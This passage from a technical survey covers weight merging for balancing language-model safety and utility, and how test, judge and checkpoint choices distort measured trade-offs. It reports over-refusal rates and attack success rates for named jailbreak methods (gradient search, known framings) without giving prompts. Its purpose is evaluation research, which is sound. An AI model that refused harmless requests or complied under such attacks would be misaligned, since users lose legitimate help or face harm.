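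Rame and colleagues tested blending on LLaMA-7B, with tasks such as summarising news and answering technical questions. For summaries, one reward graded completeness and the other factual accuracy. The blends' curve lay above the straight line between the two models trained on one reward each, and it passed through the point for a model trained on the average of the two rewards. On two summarising tasks, they also used scalarization, training a separate model for each of a range of reward weightings. They then measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where lower is better. The blends scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained models. The blends came close to scalarization with only two training runs.

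However, blends can score well along the whole path without being on the Pareto front. In Case 1, the model (1, 1) dominates every blend, even though the blends meet the condition. At a safety share of a, their losses are ½(1 − a)² and ½a², which are never higher than the parents' mixed losses of ½(1 − a) and ½a.

Rame and colleagues prove that blends are approximately Pareto optimal if the rewards are quadratic and their curvatures have the same main directions. The approximation can still be poor when a direction matters to only one objective, as in Case 1, which meets these conditions. If both objectives have the same curvature in every direction, as in Case 3, the blends trace the front exactly. The rewards in the language experiments may have had fairly similar curvatures, because both graded the quality of the same answers. Refusals and medical knowledge may depend on weights that overlap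 less, so blending could fall well short of the front.

### Fitting a surface with MAP

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, give each update its own coefficient, so the coefficients need not sum to one. (This is a different team from the one behind *TRACE*.) Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a spread of coefficients, build the merged model for each choice and measure all its scores.
2. Fit each score as a quadratic function of the coefficients.
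3. Search the fitted functions for coefficients that no others dominate. This step runs an evolutionary algorithm on the formulas and needs no further model tests.
4. Build some of the merges on the predicted front and measure their real scores.

With a safety coefficient c₁ and a domain coefficient c₂, each fitted function has the form

score ≈ e + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + a₁₁c₁² + a₁₂c₁c₂ + a₂₂c₂².

With two updates, the quadratic has six unknowns, so the developer must test at least six merges, and more to average out noise. With n updates it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 unknowns, which is 45 for eight updates. If a score has fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%, Li and colleagues pass the quadratic through an S-shaped function that keeps predictions within those limits.

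In the example with two weights, the losses really are quadratic. Six well-placed merges then recover the whole surface and separate the three cases.

| | Safety loss | Domain loss | Best merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | ½(c₁ − 1)² | ½(c₂ − 1)² | only (1, 1) |
| Case 2 | ½(c₁ − c₂ − 1)² | ½(c₂ − 1)² | only (2, 1) |
| Case 3 | ½(c₁ − c₂ − 1)² | ½(c₁ − c₂ + 1)² | all with c₁ − c₂ from −1 to 1 |

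The range of the search also matters. In Case 2, if the search only covers coefficients up to 1, the best merges it finds are at c₁ = 1, with losses of ½c₂² and ½(1 − c₂)². Even if the search maps that range perfectly, these losses trace the same false curve that averaging produced in Case 1.

Li and colleagues justify the quadratic by assuming that the updates are small and the scores vary smoothly. In their main experiments, which used eight image classifiers, the updates were only 1% to 2% as large as the starting weights. For two tasks, they tested 30 merges and compared the resulting front with one from 200 merges chosen without a fitted surface. They paired models from the two fronts and compared their scores task by task. MAP's models won 49.8% of the comparisons, so the two fronts were about equally good.

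With eight tasks, MAP won 65.6% of the comparisons, using 250 merges against the other method's 1,000. This is a weak test, because 1,000 merges allow only about 2.4 values for each of the eight coefficients. The quadratics explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 95% for two tasks. Li and colleagues also tested MAP on chest X-rays and on four Llama-3 models for different languages, but not on safety.

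They warn that MAP cannot detect when two tasks have no real trade-off. In Case 1 the front is a single merge, but small errors in the fitted functions could make it look like a short curve. Measuring the predicted merges again is therefore essential to the method.

### A sweep from base model to chat model

Scores may not change smoothly across the range of merges, even when the update is small. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended pre-trained models with their chat versions in steps of 0.1. They measured accuracy and calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example.

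The table shows part of their sweep for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests instruction following. They use ToxiGen, which concerns toxic statements about groups of people, as their safety score, so higher is better. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower is safer.

| Chat model's share | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
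| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the merge with a share of 0.4 was more accurate than both parents. Its calibration error was less than half the chat model's, but the base model was far better calibrated than the merge. One merge of Llama-3.1-8B beat both parents on both scores, with 37.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.057. But the chat model's accuracy was 37.7% and the base model's error was 0.059, so both leads could be due to chance.

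The gain no longer counts as domination when more scores are compared. At a share of 0.4, Gemma had lost nearly half of the chat model's instruction-following score and all of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen.

About two thirds of the fall in the ToxiGen score came in the first step away from the chat model, when it dropped from 86.4 to 58.2. A quadratic fitted to the scores at shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts 74 at a share of 0.9, which is 16 points too high, and the S-shaped version predicts 78. Extra tests would reduce the error, but no parabola can stay flat over half the range and then rise so suddenly. If refusals collapse in the same way, the fitted surface will show safe merges where there are none, so a developer should test several merges close to the chat model.

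For Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen fell even more sharply, from 82.8 for the chat model to 58.1 at a share of 0.9, and then hardly changed. A fall confined to the first step might also reflect a difference in how Hu and colleagues tested the unmerged chat models. Merges at shares such as 0.95 and 0.99 would show whether the drop is real.

In Hu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, merges of the base model with its chat version scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, while the base model scored 60.3. These results don't quite support their argument that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model. The gap is small, but Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, also produced merges that were less safe than either parent.

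### Learning an adjustable model

Rewarded soups and MAP need every update in storage, because the developer builds a new merge for each balance. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, store one merged model and a small adjustable part:

θ(γ) = θ₀ + Σ λₖτₖ + Σ γₖMₖ

The user sets γₖ, the importance of task k, and these values sum to one. The coefficients λₖ are the same for every user. Each Mₖ is a low-rank matrix AᵀGₖB, where all tasks share A and B and only the small matrix Gₖ differs.

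At each training step, the program draws a random set of importances γ, builds the corresponding model and adjusts the low-rank part to improve it. Chen and Kwok use a smoothed version of the largest weighted loss to reach the concave parts of a front that scalarization misses. After training, any choice of γ gives a model immediately.

One version of the method needs no data, because its losses measure only the distance from the specialists' scaled weights. Another trains the model on unlabelled images to make confident predictions, since confident classifiers tend to be more accurate. This second version took 0.28 GPU-hours to merge a satellite-image classifier with a traffic-sign classifier, compared with 0.35 for MAP, and gave better trade-offs. The adjustable part added about 0.5% to the model's size.

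In a merge of eight classifiers with equal importances, the version that used unlabelled images raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9%, while the data-free version raised it only from 69.1% to 69.2%. Being able to adjust the merge therefore did little on its own for a user with no preference between tasks. Training on images probably produced most of the gain, and the low-rank part can also move the weights outside the span of the updates.

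Chen and Kwok tested only image classifiers. Their confidence objective would also be a poor measure of safety, because a language model can comply with a harmful request as confidently as it refuses one. A developer would have to replace it with a loss on safety examples.

In *From Parameter to Representation*, Wu, Yang and colleagues avoid this training. They multiply the merged model's final internal features by a correction matrix, calculated in one step by comparing those features with the specialists'. The user's preferences determine how much each task counts in the calculation. Changing the balance between tasks is therefore very fast, but these experiments also covered only image classification.

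### Searching with few evaluations

Each merge of a language model needs a separate run through every test, so evaluations dominate the cost of a search. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, reduce their number by requiring the coefficients to sum to one. A quadratic in n coefficients then has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns. Jeong and colleagues determine them by testing each specialist alone and each equal mixture of two specialists. For two updates with shares s and 1 − s, three tests give

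score(s) ≈ s(2s − 1) · M₁ + (1 − s)(1 − 2s) · M₂ + 4s(1 − s) · M₁₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are the specialists' scores and M₁₂ is the score of their equal mixture.

Jeong and colleagues included refusals in their tests, and compared SLIM with MAP and an evolutionary search on the same models. They merged eight models specialized in instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. SLIM needed 36 evaluations, which took 5.2 GPU-hours for Gemma-2-9B and 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then chose the merge with the highest predicted average over the five areas, so SLIM returns one model rather than a front. But the same 36 evaluations also determine a quadratic for each area, so a developer could estimate a front without running any more.

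The table compares the average scores of the chosen merges. The tuning scores come from the tests that guided each search, and the held-out scores come from other tests in the same five areas.

| Method | Merges tested | Gemma, tuning | Gemma, held-out | Llama, tuning | Llama, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 50.1 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 33.2 |
| SLIM | 36 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
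| MAP | 45 | 56.7 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| MAP | 135 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 45.3 |
| Evolutionary search | 200 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 64.6 | 45.5 |

SLIM did well for the number of evaluations it used, but MAP with 45 evaluations is a weak comparison because it has 45 unknowns to fit, which leaves no extra evaluations to average out noise. Much of SLIM's advantage came from its choice of merges to test. On the tuning tests, the best of the 36 tested merges scored 65.3 on Gemma and 57.4 on Llama, about the same as the merges chosen from the fitted surface.

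Jeong and colleagues tested the surface on 150 other mixtures of the eight specialists. The predicted average was off by 1.9 points on Gemma and 1.1 on Llama. The error was larger for safety than for any other area, at 9.2 points on Gemma and 4.4 on Llama, but safety scores also varied the most, and the surface still ranked the mixtures well. For the merge that SLIM chose for Gemma, the surface predicted that the model would refuse 96.0% of harmful requests, but it refused 84.4%. Searching for the highest prediction tends to favor merges whose scores the surface overestimates, so a developer should measure safety again on the chosen merge.

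The safety gains also depended on the test. On HarmBench, which guided the search, the chosen merges refused more requests than their safest ingredients, at 84.4% against 75.6% for Gemma and 81.2% against 71.6% for Llama. On the held-out WildGuardTest, they refused fewer, at 58.5% against 65.7% for Gemma and 75.2% against 78.9% for Llama. These scores count only refusals of harmful requests, though a separate check for over-refusal did not change SLIM's rank on Llama.

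Requiring the coefficients to sum to one can hide better merges. In Case 1, SLIM's three evaluations would perfectly map the false curve that averaging produces, but miss the model at (1, 1). The constraint may also have hidden better merges in the real experiments. On Llama, the evolutionary search reached its higher tuning scores with coefficients summing to between 2.5 and 2.8. Multiplying all of SLIM's coefficients by 1.5 also raised Gemma's held-out average from 50.6 to 53.7, although rescaling did not help on Llama.

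Giving each layer its own coefficient widens the search further but makes a full quadratic impractical, since it would have 703 unknowns for the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. In *AP-BMM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how untested merges will perform from similar tested ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They merged the reasoning and chat versions of Qwen3-4B to get more correct answers in science and mathematics with less generated text, and did not include a safety objective.

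AP-BMM starts with eight random merges. It then repeatedly selects merges with a large expected gain in hypervolume, the area of scores that the tested models dominate. It makes a first estimate of which layers matter most from differences between the parent models' weights and activations. Each graphics processor receives a new merge as soon as it finishes the last one. The 32 merges after the random ones took 9.8 hours on four processors, compared with 15.7 hours for a search that waited for each batch to finish.

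AP-BMM reached a hypervolume of 1.33 with 40 merges in total, while the best method with one coefficient for the whole model reached 1.09 with 80. The three other layer-by-layer searches reached between 1.13 and 1.17. Chen and colleagues ran each search only once, so luck may explain some of AP-BMM's lead over those three. But all four layer-by-layer searches beat every whole-model method while using half as many merges. A trade-off curve drawn with one coefficient per update can therefore miss better merges of the same parent models.

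### Models that the map leaves out

Even a perfect map covers only merges of the updates that went into it, and other training can produce better models, sometimes much better. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over 20 random sets of preferences between tasks. For two image tasks, MAP's merges scored 70.7%, while a single model trained on both tasks together scored 73.6%. For eight tasks, the scores were 73.0% and 89.1%. Rame and colleagues allow for this limit by defining the front relative to a particular training procedure, since better data or training could improve every model they compared.

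A complete map can even make two compatible objectives look exactly like a real conflict. Take the losses from Case 1, where the model (1, 1) is perfect for both safety and the domain. Suppose that both training runs caused needless drift, so that the safety update is (1, −1) and the domain update is (−1, 1). Every merge then has the form (t, −t), where t = c₁ − c₂, and its losses are

safety loss = ½(t − 1)² and domain loss = ½(t + 1)².

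These are the losses from Case 3, and no choice of coefficients can produce a merge beyond that front. But retraining the safety update without its drift would change that update to (1, 0). Merging the retrained update at a coefficient of 2 with the old domain update would then give (1, 1), with no loss on either objective.

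## How the choice of tests changes the apparent conflict

Researchers draw trade-off curves from test scores, and the same weights can score very differently on different tests. Changing the prompts, judge or scoring rule can therefore make a conflict between safety and skill appear, disappear or reverse without any change to the model.

### Different prompts and judges

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much the choice of tests matters for fine-tuned models. They used LoRA to train the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless data sets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). For each model and data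 set, they used four LoRA settings and saved a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) after each of five passes over the data.

They then sent the models 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. For the models trained on Alpaca, a second judge, released with the SORRY-Bench test, checked whether the reply complied with the request.

Mathematics training made Llama-3.1-8B look safer on one set of prompts and less safe on another. The trained model gave harmful replies much less often than the original on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, but more often on 500 requests from the BeaverTails collection. Llama Guard classified the replies in both tests. SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical or legal advice that a model may be unqualified to give, whereas the team had used GPT-4o to pick BeaverTails requests with clearly harmful intent. A pooled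 safety score therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind it includes.

The two judges also gave different results. Compliance rates were generally higher than rates of unsafe replies, because models sometimes gave a safe answer instead of refusing. For Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe replies often fell between the first and fifth training pass while compliance rose, so the same checkpoints appeared to become safer by one measure and less safe by the other.

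Utility scores vary just as much. The original Llama-3.1-8B chat model solved 45.9% of GSM8K problems in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, 73.8% in Djuhera and colleagues', and 82.4% in Qi and colleagues'. Fine-tuning added 22.5 points in the first study and about 4 points in each of the other two. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted answers with fixed text patterns and note that small differences in format may have lowered some scores. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning to format its answers. A merge that weakened this formatting would lower the test score even if the model's mathematical ability stayed the same.

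### Replies that make no sense

Fine-tuning on ARC raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 78.2% to 86.9% and its rate of unsafe replies from 27.0% to 48.7%. This apparently steep trade-off probably comes from the single-character replies described earlier, which Llama Guard often misjudged. Training on BoolQ also led to one-word replies. When asked for help hiding the evidence of a killing, the trained Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE". Llama Guard gave this reply the same verdict as the original model's, which began with a refusal but then offered practical tips.

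Another judge could reverse the result. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judges to count incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. Under that rule, training on ARC would probably have appeared to make the model both safer and more accurate. Neither verdict is satisfactory, because a stray letter does not show how the model would respond if it answered in sentences. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids the problem by having its judge use one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that contains harmful material.

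Broken merges often look safe, like the DARE merge described earlier, which had a 0% attack success rate. Jeong and colleagues found a more gradual example by multiplying all the coefficients of their SLIM merges by the same number. The table gives accuracy on mathematics and coding and the share of harmful requests refused, all in percent.

| Coefficients multiplied by | Gemma, maths | Gemma, refusals | Llama, maths | Llama, coding | Llama, refusals |
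|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 57.2 | 81.2 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 94.7 | 77.1 | 0.4 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 98.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 81.6 |

At three times the original coefficients, the Llama merge could do almost no mathematics and no coding, yet its refusal score barely changed. The classifier apparently counted useless output as refusal. On Gemma, refusals rose as mathematics got worse, which looks like a typical conflict between safety and utility. Some of those refusals may be real, since tripling every coefficient also triples the safety update. But general damage to the model could produce the same pattern, and the refusal score alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

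### Errors by the judges

Judges also make mistakes on coherent replies. Suppose a judge flags a share s of the harmful replies and, wrongly, a share f of the harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is p, its measured rate is

p · s + (1 − p) · f.

If a judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and both shares are the same for two models, the measured difference between the models is (s − f) times the true difference. The difference shrinks, but the safer model still gets the lower measured rate as long as s is larger than f. The ranking becomes unreliable when s or f differs between the models. Suppose a chat model and a merged model both give harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 5% of the chat model's harmless replies and 20% of the merged model's, perhaps because their style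 is unusual, the measured rates are 13.5% and 27%, so merging appears to double the rate of harmful replies even though the true rate is unchanged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that an automatic judge's errors depend on which model's replies it is judging. The study compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests, taken from four models under five kinds of attack. In a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

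These figures make the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. The human labels cover only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so easy cases, such as plain refusals, are mostly missing. SkillSafe-Bench, by Ma and colleagues, compared judges with hand labels on a more ordinary mixture of 100 replies. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.78 for the HarmBench judge and 0.42 for Llama Guard. Judges therefore seem fairly reliable on typical replies and poor on doubtful ones, which attacks may produce more often.

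Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker who collects 1,000 harmless replies to the same request has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest apparent success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

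Adding more judges helps only partly. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges had an overall agreement of about 0.23 on a similar scale. Judges that look for compliance differed systematically from those that check replies against a list of hazards. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. For some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

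Judging errors accounted for most of an apparent safety gain in SkillSafe-Bench. When Ma and colleagues merged a mathematics update into Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 0.6, the attack success rate on 400 fixed requests fell from 20% to 10%. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 17% to 8%. The update seemed to improve both safety and skill, but most of the safety gain came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The study's two judges had rated 21% of the replies to these requests as harmful. HarmBench's official check, which compares each reply with the protected text, flagged none of the replies from either the original models or the merges. The original models had not been reproducing the texts, so the update had little real harm to remove.

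### Which checkpoint to compare

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also retested Safe LoRA, which projects some layers of a finished update onto directions taken from safety training. Each method had 20 checkpoints per model and data set. The team reported the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA, and both the most accurate and the least harmful for Safe LoRA. The table shows three of the 16 combinations, with accuracy first and then the rate of unsafe replies, in percent.

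| Model and data | Original | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.70 / 27.01 | 72.78 / 8.46 | 79.08 / 6.94 | 78.09 / 6.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.73 / 6.80 | 77.73 / 5.71 | 75.93 / 9.74 | 67.80 / 6.57 |

If you compare the most accurate checkpoints, Safe LoRA slightly reduces accuracy but improves safety on Llama, improves both on Qwen3-4B, and worsens both on Qwen3-8B. A study that tested only one of these models could have reached any of these three conclusions, depending on which one it used.

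Llama solved only nine fewer GSM8K problems, which could be chance, while its rate of unsafe replies fell by more than half. The least harmful checkpoint, however, is 18 points less accurate than the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint, and only about a dozen fewer of its 1,840 replies were unsafe. Choosing the checkpoint by safety alone therefore makes the conflict look far more severe than it needs to be.

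The selection also favours Safe LoRA on safety, because the table has no LoRA checkpoint chosen for low harm. The rate of unsafe replies changed considerably during training, usually rising in the first pass or two and then falling, so some LoRA checkpoints may have been safer than the one shown. Choosing the lowest of many noisy measurements also exaggerates safety. If 20 checkpoints all had a true rate of 5% and independent errors, the lowest measured rate would be about 4% on average. Despite this bias, ordinary LoRA beat both Safe LoRA checkpoints on both scores on Qwen3-8B.

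The random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples, also adds noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the SORRY-Bench requests, depending only on the seed. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same weights five times with randomly sampled replies, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A difference of a few points between two methods, each trained and tested once, is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

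### Fixed and adaptive tests

Most merging studies use only static tests, in which the requests are fixed. Ma and colleagues also tried several known attacks on their models. One uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes compliance more likely. Another tries six widely known ways of framing a request and keeps the reply that looks least like a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for six models before and after merging with a mathematics update at a coefficient of 0.6, based on 50 requests per model.

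| Model | Attack | Original, fixed | Original, attacked | Merged, fixed | Merged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | gradient search | 24% | 48% | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gradient search | 20% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | gradient search | 50% | 50% | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | known framings | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | known framings | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
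| Phi-4-mini | known framings | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

On fixed requests, the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama merges look almost equally safe. Under the gradient search, the Qwen merge is more than twice as vulnerable, although with 50 requests the margins of error overlap. The difference is clearer under the other attacks. The known framings worked on 66% to 76% of requests for Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% for Llama's. A longer gradient search raised the rate to 40% on Qwen and left it at 12% on Llama. Gemma had the lowest rate of all six models on fixed requests, but the known framings worked on most requests.

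The original models already differed in the same way, so merging did not cause most of this vulnerability. The attacked Qwen2.5-7B merge was less vulnerable than its original, partly because of the copyright requests, and the Gemma merge was about as vulnerable as its original. Only Qwen2.5-14B became noticeably more vulnerable to the framings after merging, by eight requests out of 50, but the gradient search's success rate on that model fell from 20% to 10%. Differences between a Qwen merge and a Llama merge therefore mostly reflect differences between the original models. To measure the effect of merging, a developer has to attack the original model as well.

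Adaptive tests can also flatten a trade-off curve. When Ma and colleagues raised the coefficient of the uncensored update on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, the rate rose from 30% to 66% on the 50 fixed requests but only from 40% to 58% under the gradient search. On Llama, it rose from 24% to 42% on the fixed requests and from 30% to 34% under the search. An attacker could already get around much of the safety that the merge removed on fixed prompts.

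However, the flattening is partly due to weak attacks. On Qwen at a coefficient of 1.0, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 66% for the plain requests. A real attacker would keep the plain request whenever it worked, so the true rate must be at least 66%. Relying on a single attack can be misleading. The gradient search never succeeded against the original Gemma, but the framings worked 64% of the time. For the original Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 20% under an attack spread over several turns of conversation, 48% under the gradient search and 76% under the framings. Ma and colleagues ran the conversational attack with a small attacking model, which probably explains its low rate.

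Differences between merging methods can also depend on the attack. For the uncensored update on Qwen, the gradient search succeeded 24% of the time against a layer-selecting merge based on SafeMERGE and 36% of the time against Ma and colleagues' own method. The framings succeeded 74% and 76% of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues suspect that changing whole layers made the gradient search harder without making the model safer.

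### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of mathematics or coding rarely include harmless requests that sound dangerous. A merged model can therefore start refusing such requests without its utility score falling, so these tests can miss usefulness lost by making the model safer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) suggests that models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. Of its four models, the one that refused harmless prompts most often also refused harmful prompts most often, at 90.85%.

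Jeong and colleagues checked this for SLIM and ten other ways of choosing merges, using 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts from WildGuardTest. They combined the two refusal rates in a balanced score:

(harmful requests refused + 100 − harmless requests refused) / 2,

with both rates in percent. A model that refuses everything scores 50, as does one that refuses nothing. The table shows three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The averages cover the held-out tests in instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety, and the rank among the 11 methods is in brackets.

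| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Balanced score | Ordinary average | Average with balanced score | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, 36 merges tested | 75.6% | 16.3% | 79.6 | 47.3 (1) | 48.1 (2) | 40.2 (3) |
| Gaussian-process search, 36 merges | 48.4% | 5.0% | 71.7 | 42.8 (5) | 47.5 (4) | 41.4 (2) |
| Evolutionary search, 200 merges | 52.6% | 3.3% | 74.6 | 45.7 (3) | 50.1 (1) | 44.0 (1) |

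On Llama, SLIM's merge refused more harmless prompts than any other method's, at 11.5% of ordinary ones and 21.5% of those worded like an attack. SLIM still led the methods limited to 36 tested merges, but the evolutionary search overtook it in the overall ranking. Without the safety score, SLIM fell to third. On Gemma-2-9B, where its merge refused only 5.6% of the harmless prompts, it ranked fourth with either safety score and third without one.

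On Llama, the evolutionary search would have replaced SLIM at the top under the balanced score even if both models had refused the same share of harmless requests. The search led by about 15 points in total over the four areas other than safety, while SLIM refused 23 percentage points more of the harmful requests. This put SLIM ahead in the ordinary average. The balanced score divides refusals of harmful requests by two, which cuts SLIM's lead there to 11.5 points, less than the search's lead in the other areas.

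## How to report and compare trade-off curves

A study that compares merging methods has to draw a conclusion from many pairs of safety and utility scores. That conclusion can depend on how the study summarises each curve, how many test prompts it uses and how much tuning each method received.

### Hypervolume and the reference point

Hypervolume summarizes a whole trade-off curve as one number. With two scores, such as safety and utility, each model that beats a chosen reference point on both scores covers the rectangle between that point and its own scores. The hypervolume is the total area that a method's models cover, with overlaps counted once.

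Suppose method A has produced two models with (safety, utility) scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), and method B has produced one at (0.75, 0.7). From the reference point (0, 0), the hypervolumes are

A: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.63

B: 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525,

so A wins. From (0.5, 0.4) they are

A: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.07

B: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075,

and B wins with the same three models.

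The two verdicts differ because they assume different user requirements. If users are equally likely to set any pair of minimum safety and utility scores between 0 and 1, A has a suitable model for 63% of pairs and B for 52.5%. If nobody would accept a safety score below 0.5 or a utility score below 0.4, the possible pairs fill an area of only 0.3, and A has a suitable model for 23% of them and B for 25%. A distant reference point gives more weight to models at the ends of a curve, because it includes many requirements that are strict on one score and very loose on the other.

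There is no agreed rule for choosing the point. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reports that a common practice is to take each score's worst value on the combined front of all methods and go a tenth of the score's range beyond it. The next table applies this rule to A and B, first without and then with a method C, whose models score (0.95, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9).

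| Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.63 | 0.525 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.07 | 0.075 |
| (0.57, 0.47), common rule for A and B | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| (0.125, 0.02), common rule for A, B and C | 0.515 | 0.425 |

Adding C reverses the order of A and B, although C is unrelated to both. The rule can also hide differences between weak methods. A model outside the region defined by the reference point adds nothing to the hypervolume, however close it is to the boundary (*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, 2026).

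Researchers can avoid both problems by fixing the reference point before testing, at the lowest safety and utility that anyone would accept in a deployed model. This also prevents broken merges from adding to the hypervolume. For example, a model with perfect safety and a utility of 0.01 adds nothing to the hypervolume measured from (0.5, 0.4), even though neither A nor B dominates it.

### Safety at a fixed level of utility

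A developer who knows the minimum utility they need can compare the safest model from each method among those that meet it. If the minimum is 0.7, B's model is safer, with a safety score of 0.75 against 0.6. If it is 0.5, A's is safer, with 0.9 against 0.75. If it is 0.8, only A has a model that qualifies.

Hypervolume can mislead such a developer. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* gives an example with two sets of software tests, scored by code coverage and running cost. The first set has a hypervolume of 0.77 and the second 0.43, and the first also scores better on seven other measures. But a team that needs full coverage would choose the second, which achieves it at a cost of 450 instead of 500.

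A utility floor is the better choice for a particular product, and hypervolume is better for a general comparison whose readers will have different requirements. If the limit is on harm rather than utility, the developer can fix the highest acceptable attack success rate and compare utility.

Methods rarely produce models exactly at the floor. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) solves a similar problem for unlearning, or making a model forget chosen data. It mixes each unlearned model's weights with the original's until all methods perform similarly on the data they should retain, then compares how much they have forgotten. A merging study can do the same by adjusting each method's coefficients until its model just reaches the floor. Building and testing that model is more reliable than interpolating its score from two tested models, because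 safety can fall suddenly between them.

### Error margins

If a model gives harmful replies to a share p of n test prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 prompts and a measured rate of 18%, the 95% margin of error is ±4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 22%. With 50 prompts, the margin is ±11 points. For samples this small, SkillSafe-Bench uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate when rates are near 0% or 100%. When a merged Llama model failed on 6 of 50 requests, the interval ran from 6% to 24%.

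Two models tested on the same prompts can be compared more precisely, because both find some prompts hard and others easy. Suppose one has a rate of 18% and the other 14% on the same 400 prompts. Treating them as separate samples gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of 5. But if only the first model fails on 6% of the prompts and only the second on 2%, the margin for the paired difference is

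1.96 · √((0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²)/400) = 0.027,

and the difference is clear. Studies should therefore publish the result for each prompt as well as the averages.

The choice of prompts also affects the results. Ma and colleagues first ran their attacks on the first requests in the list, which inflated the average gap between attacked and plain success rates to about 25 points. They then switched to a random sample, on which the gap for the Qwen mathematics merges was 17 points, with an interval from 9 to 25.

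### Picking from many noisy merges

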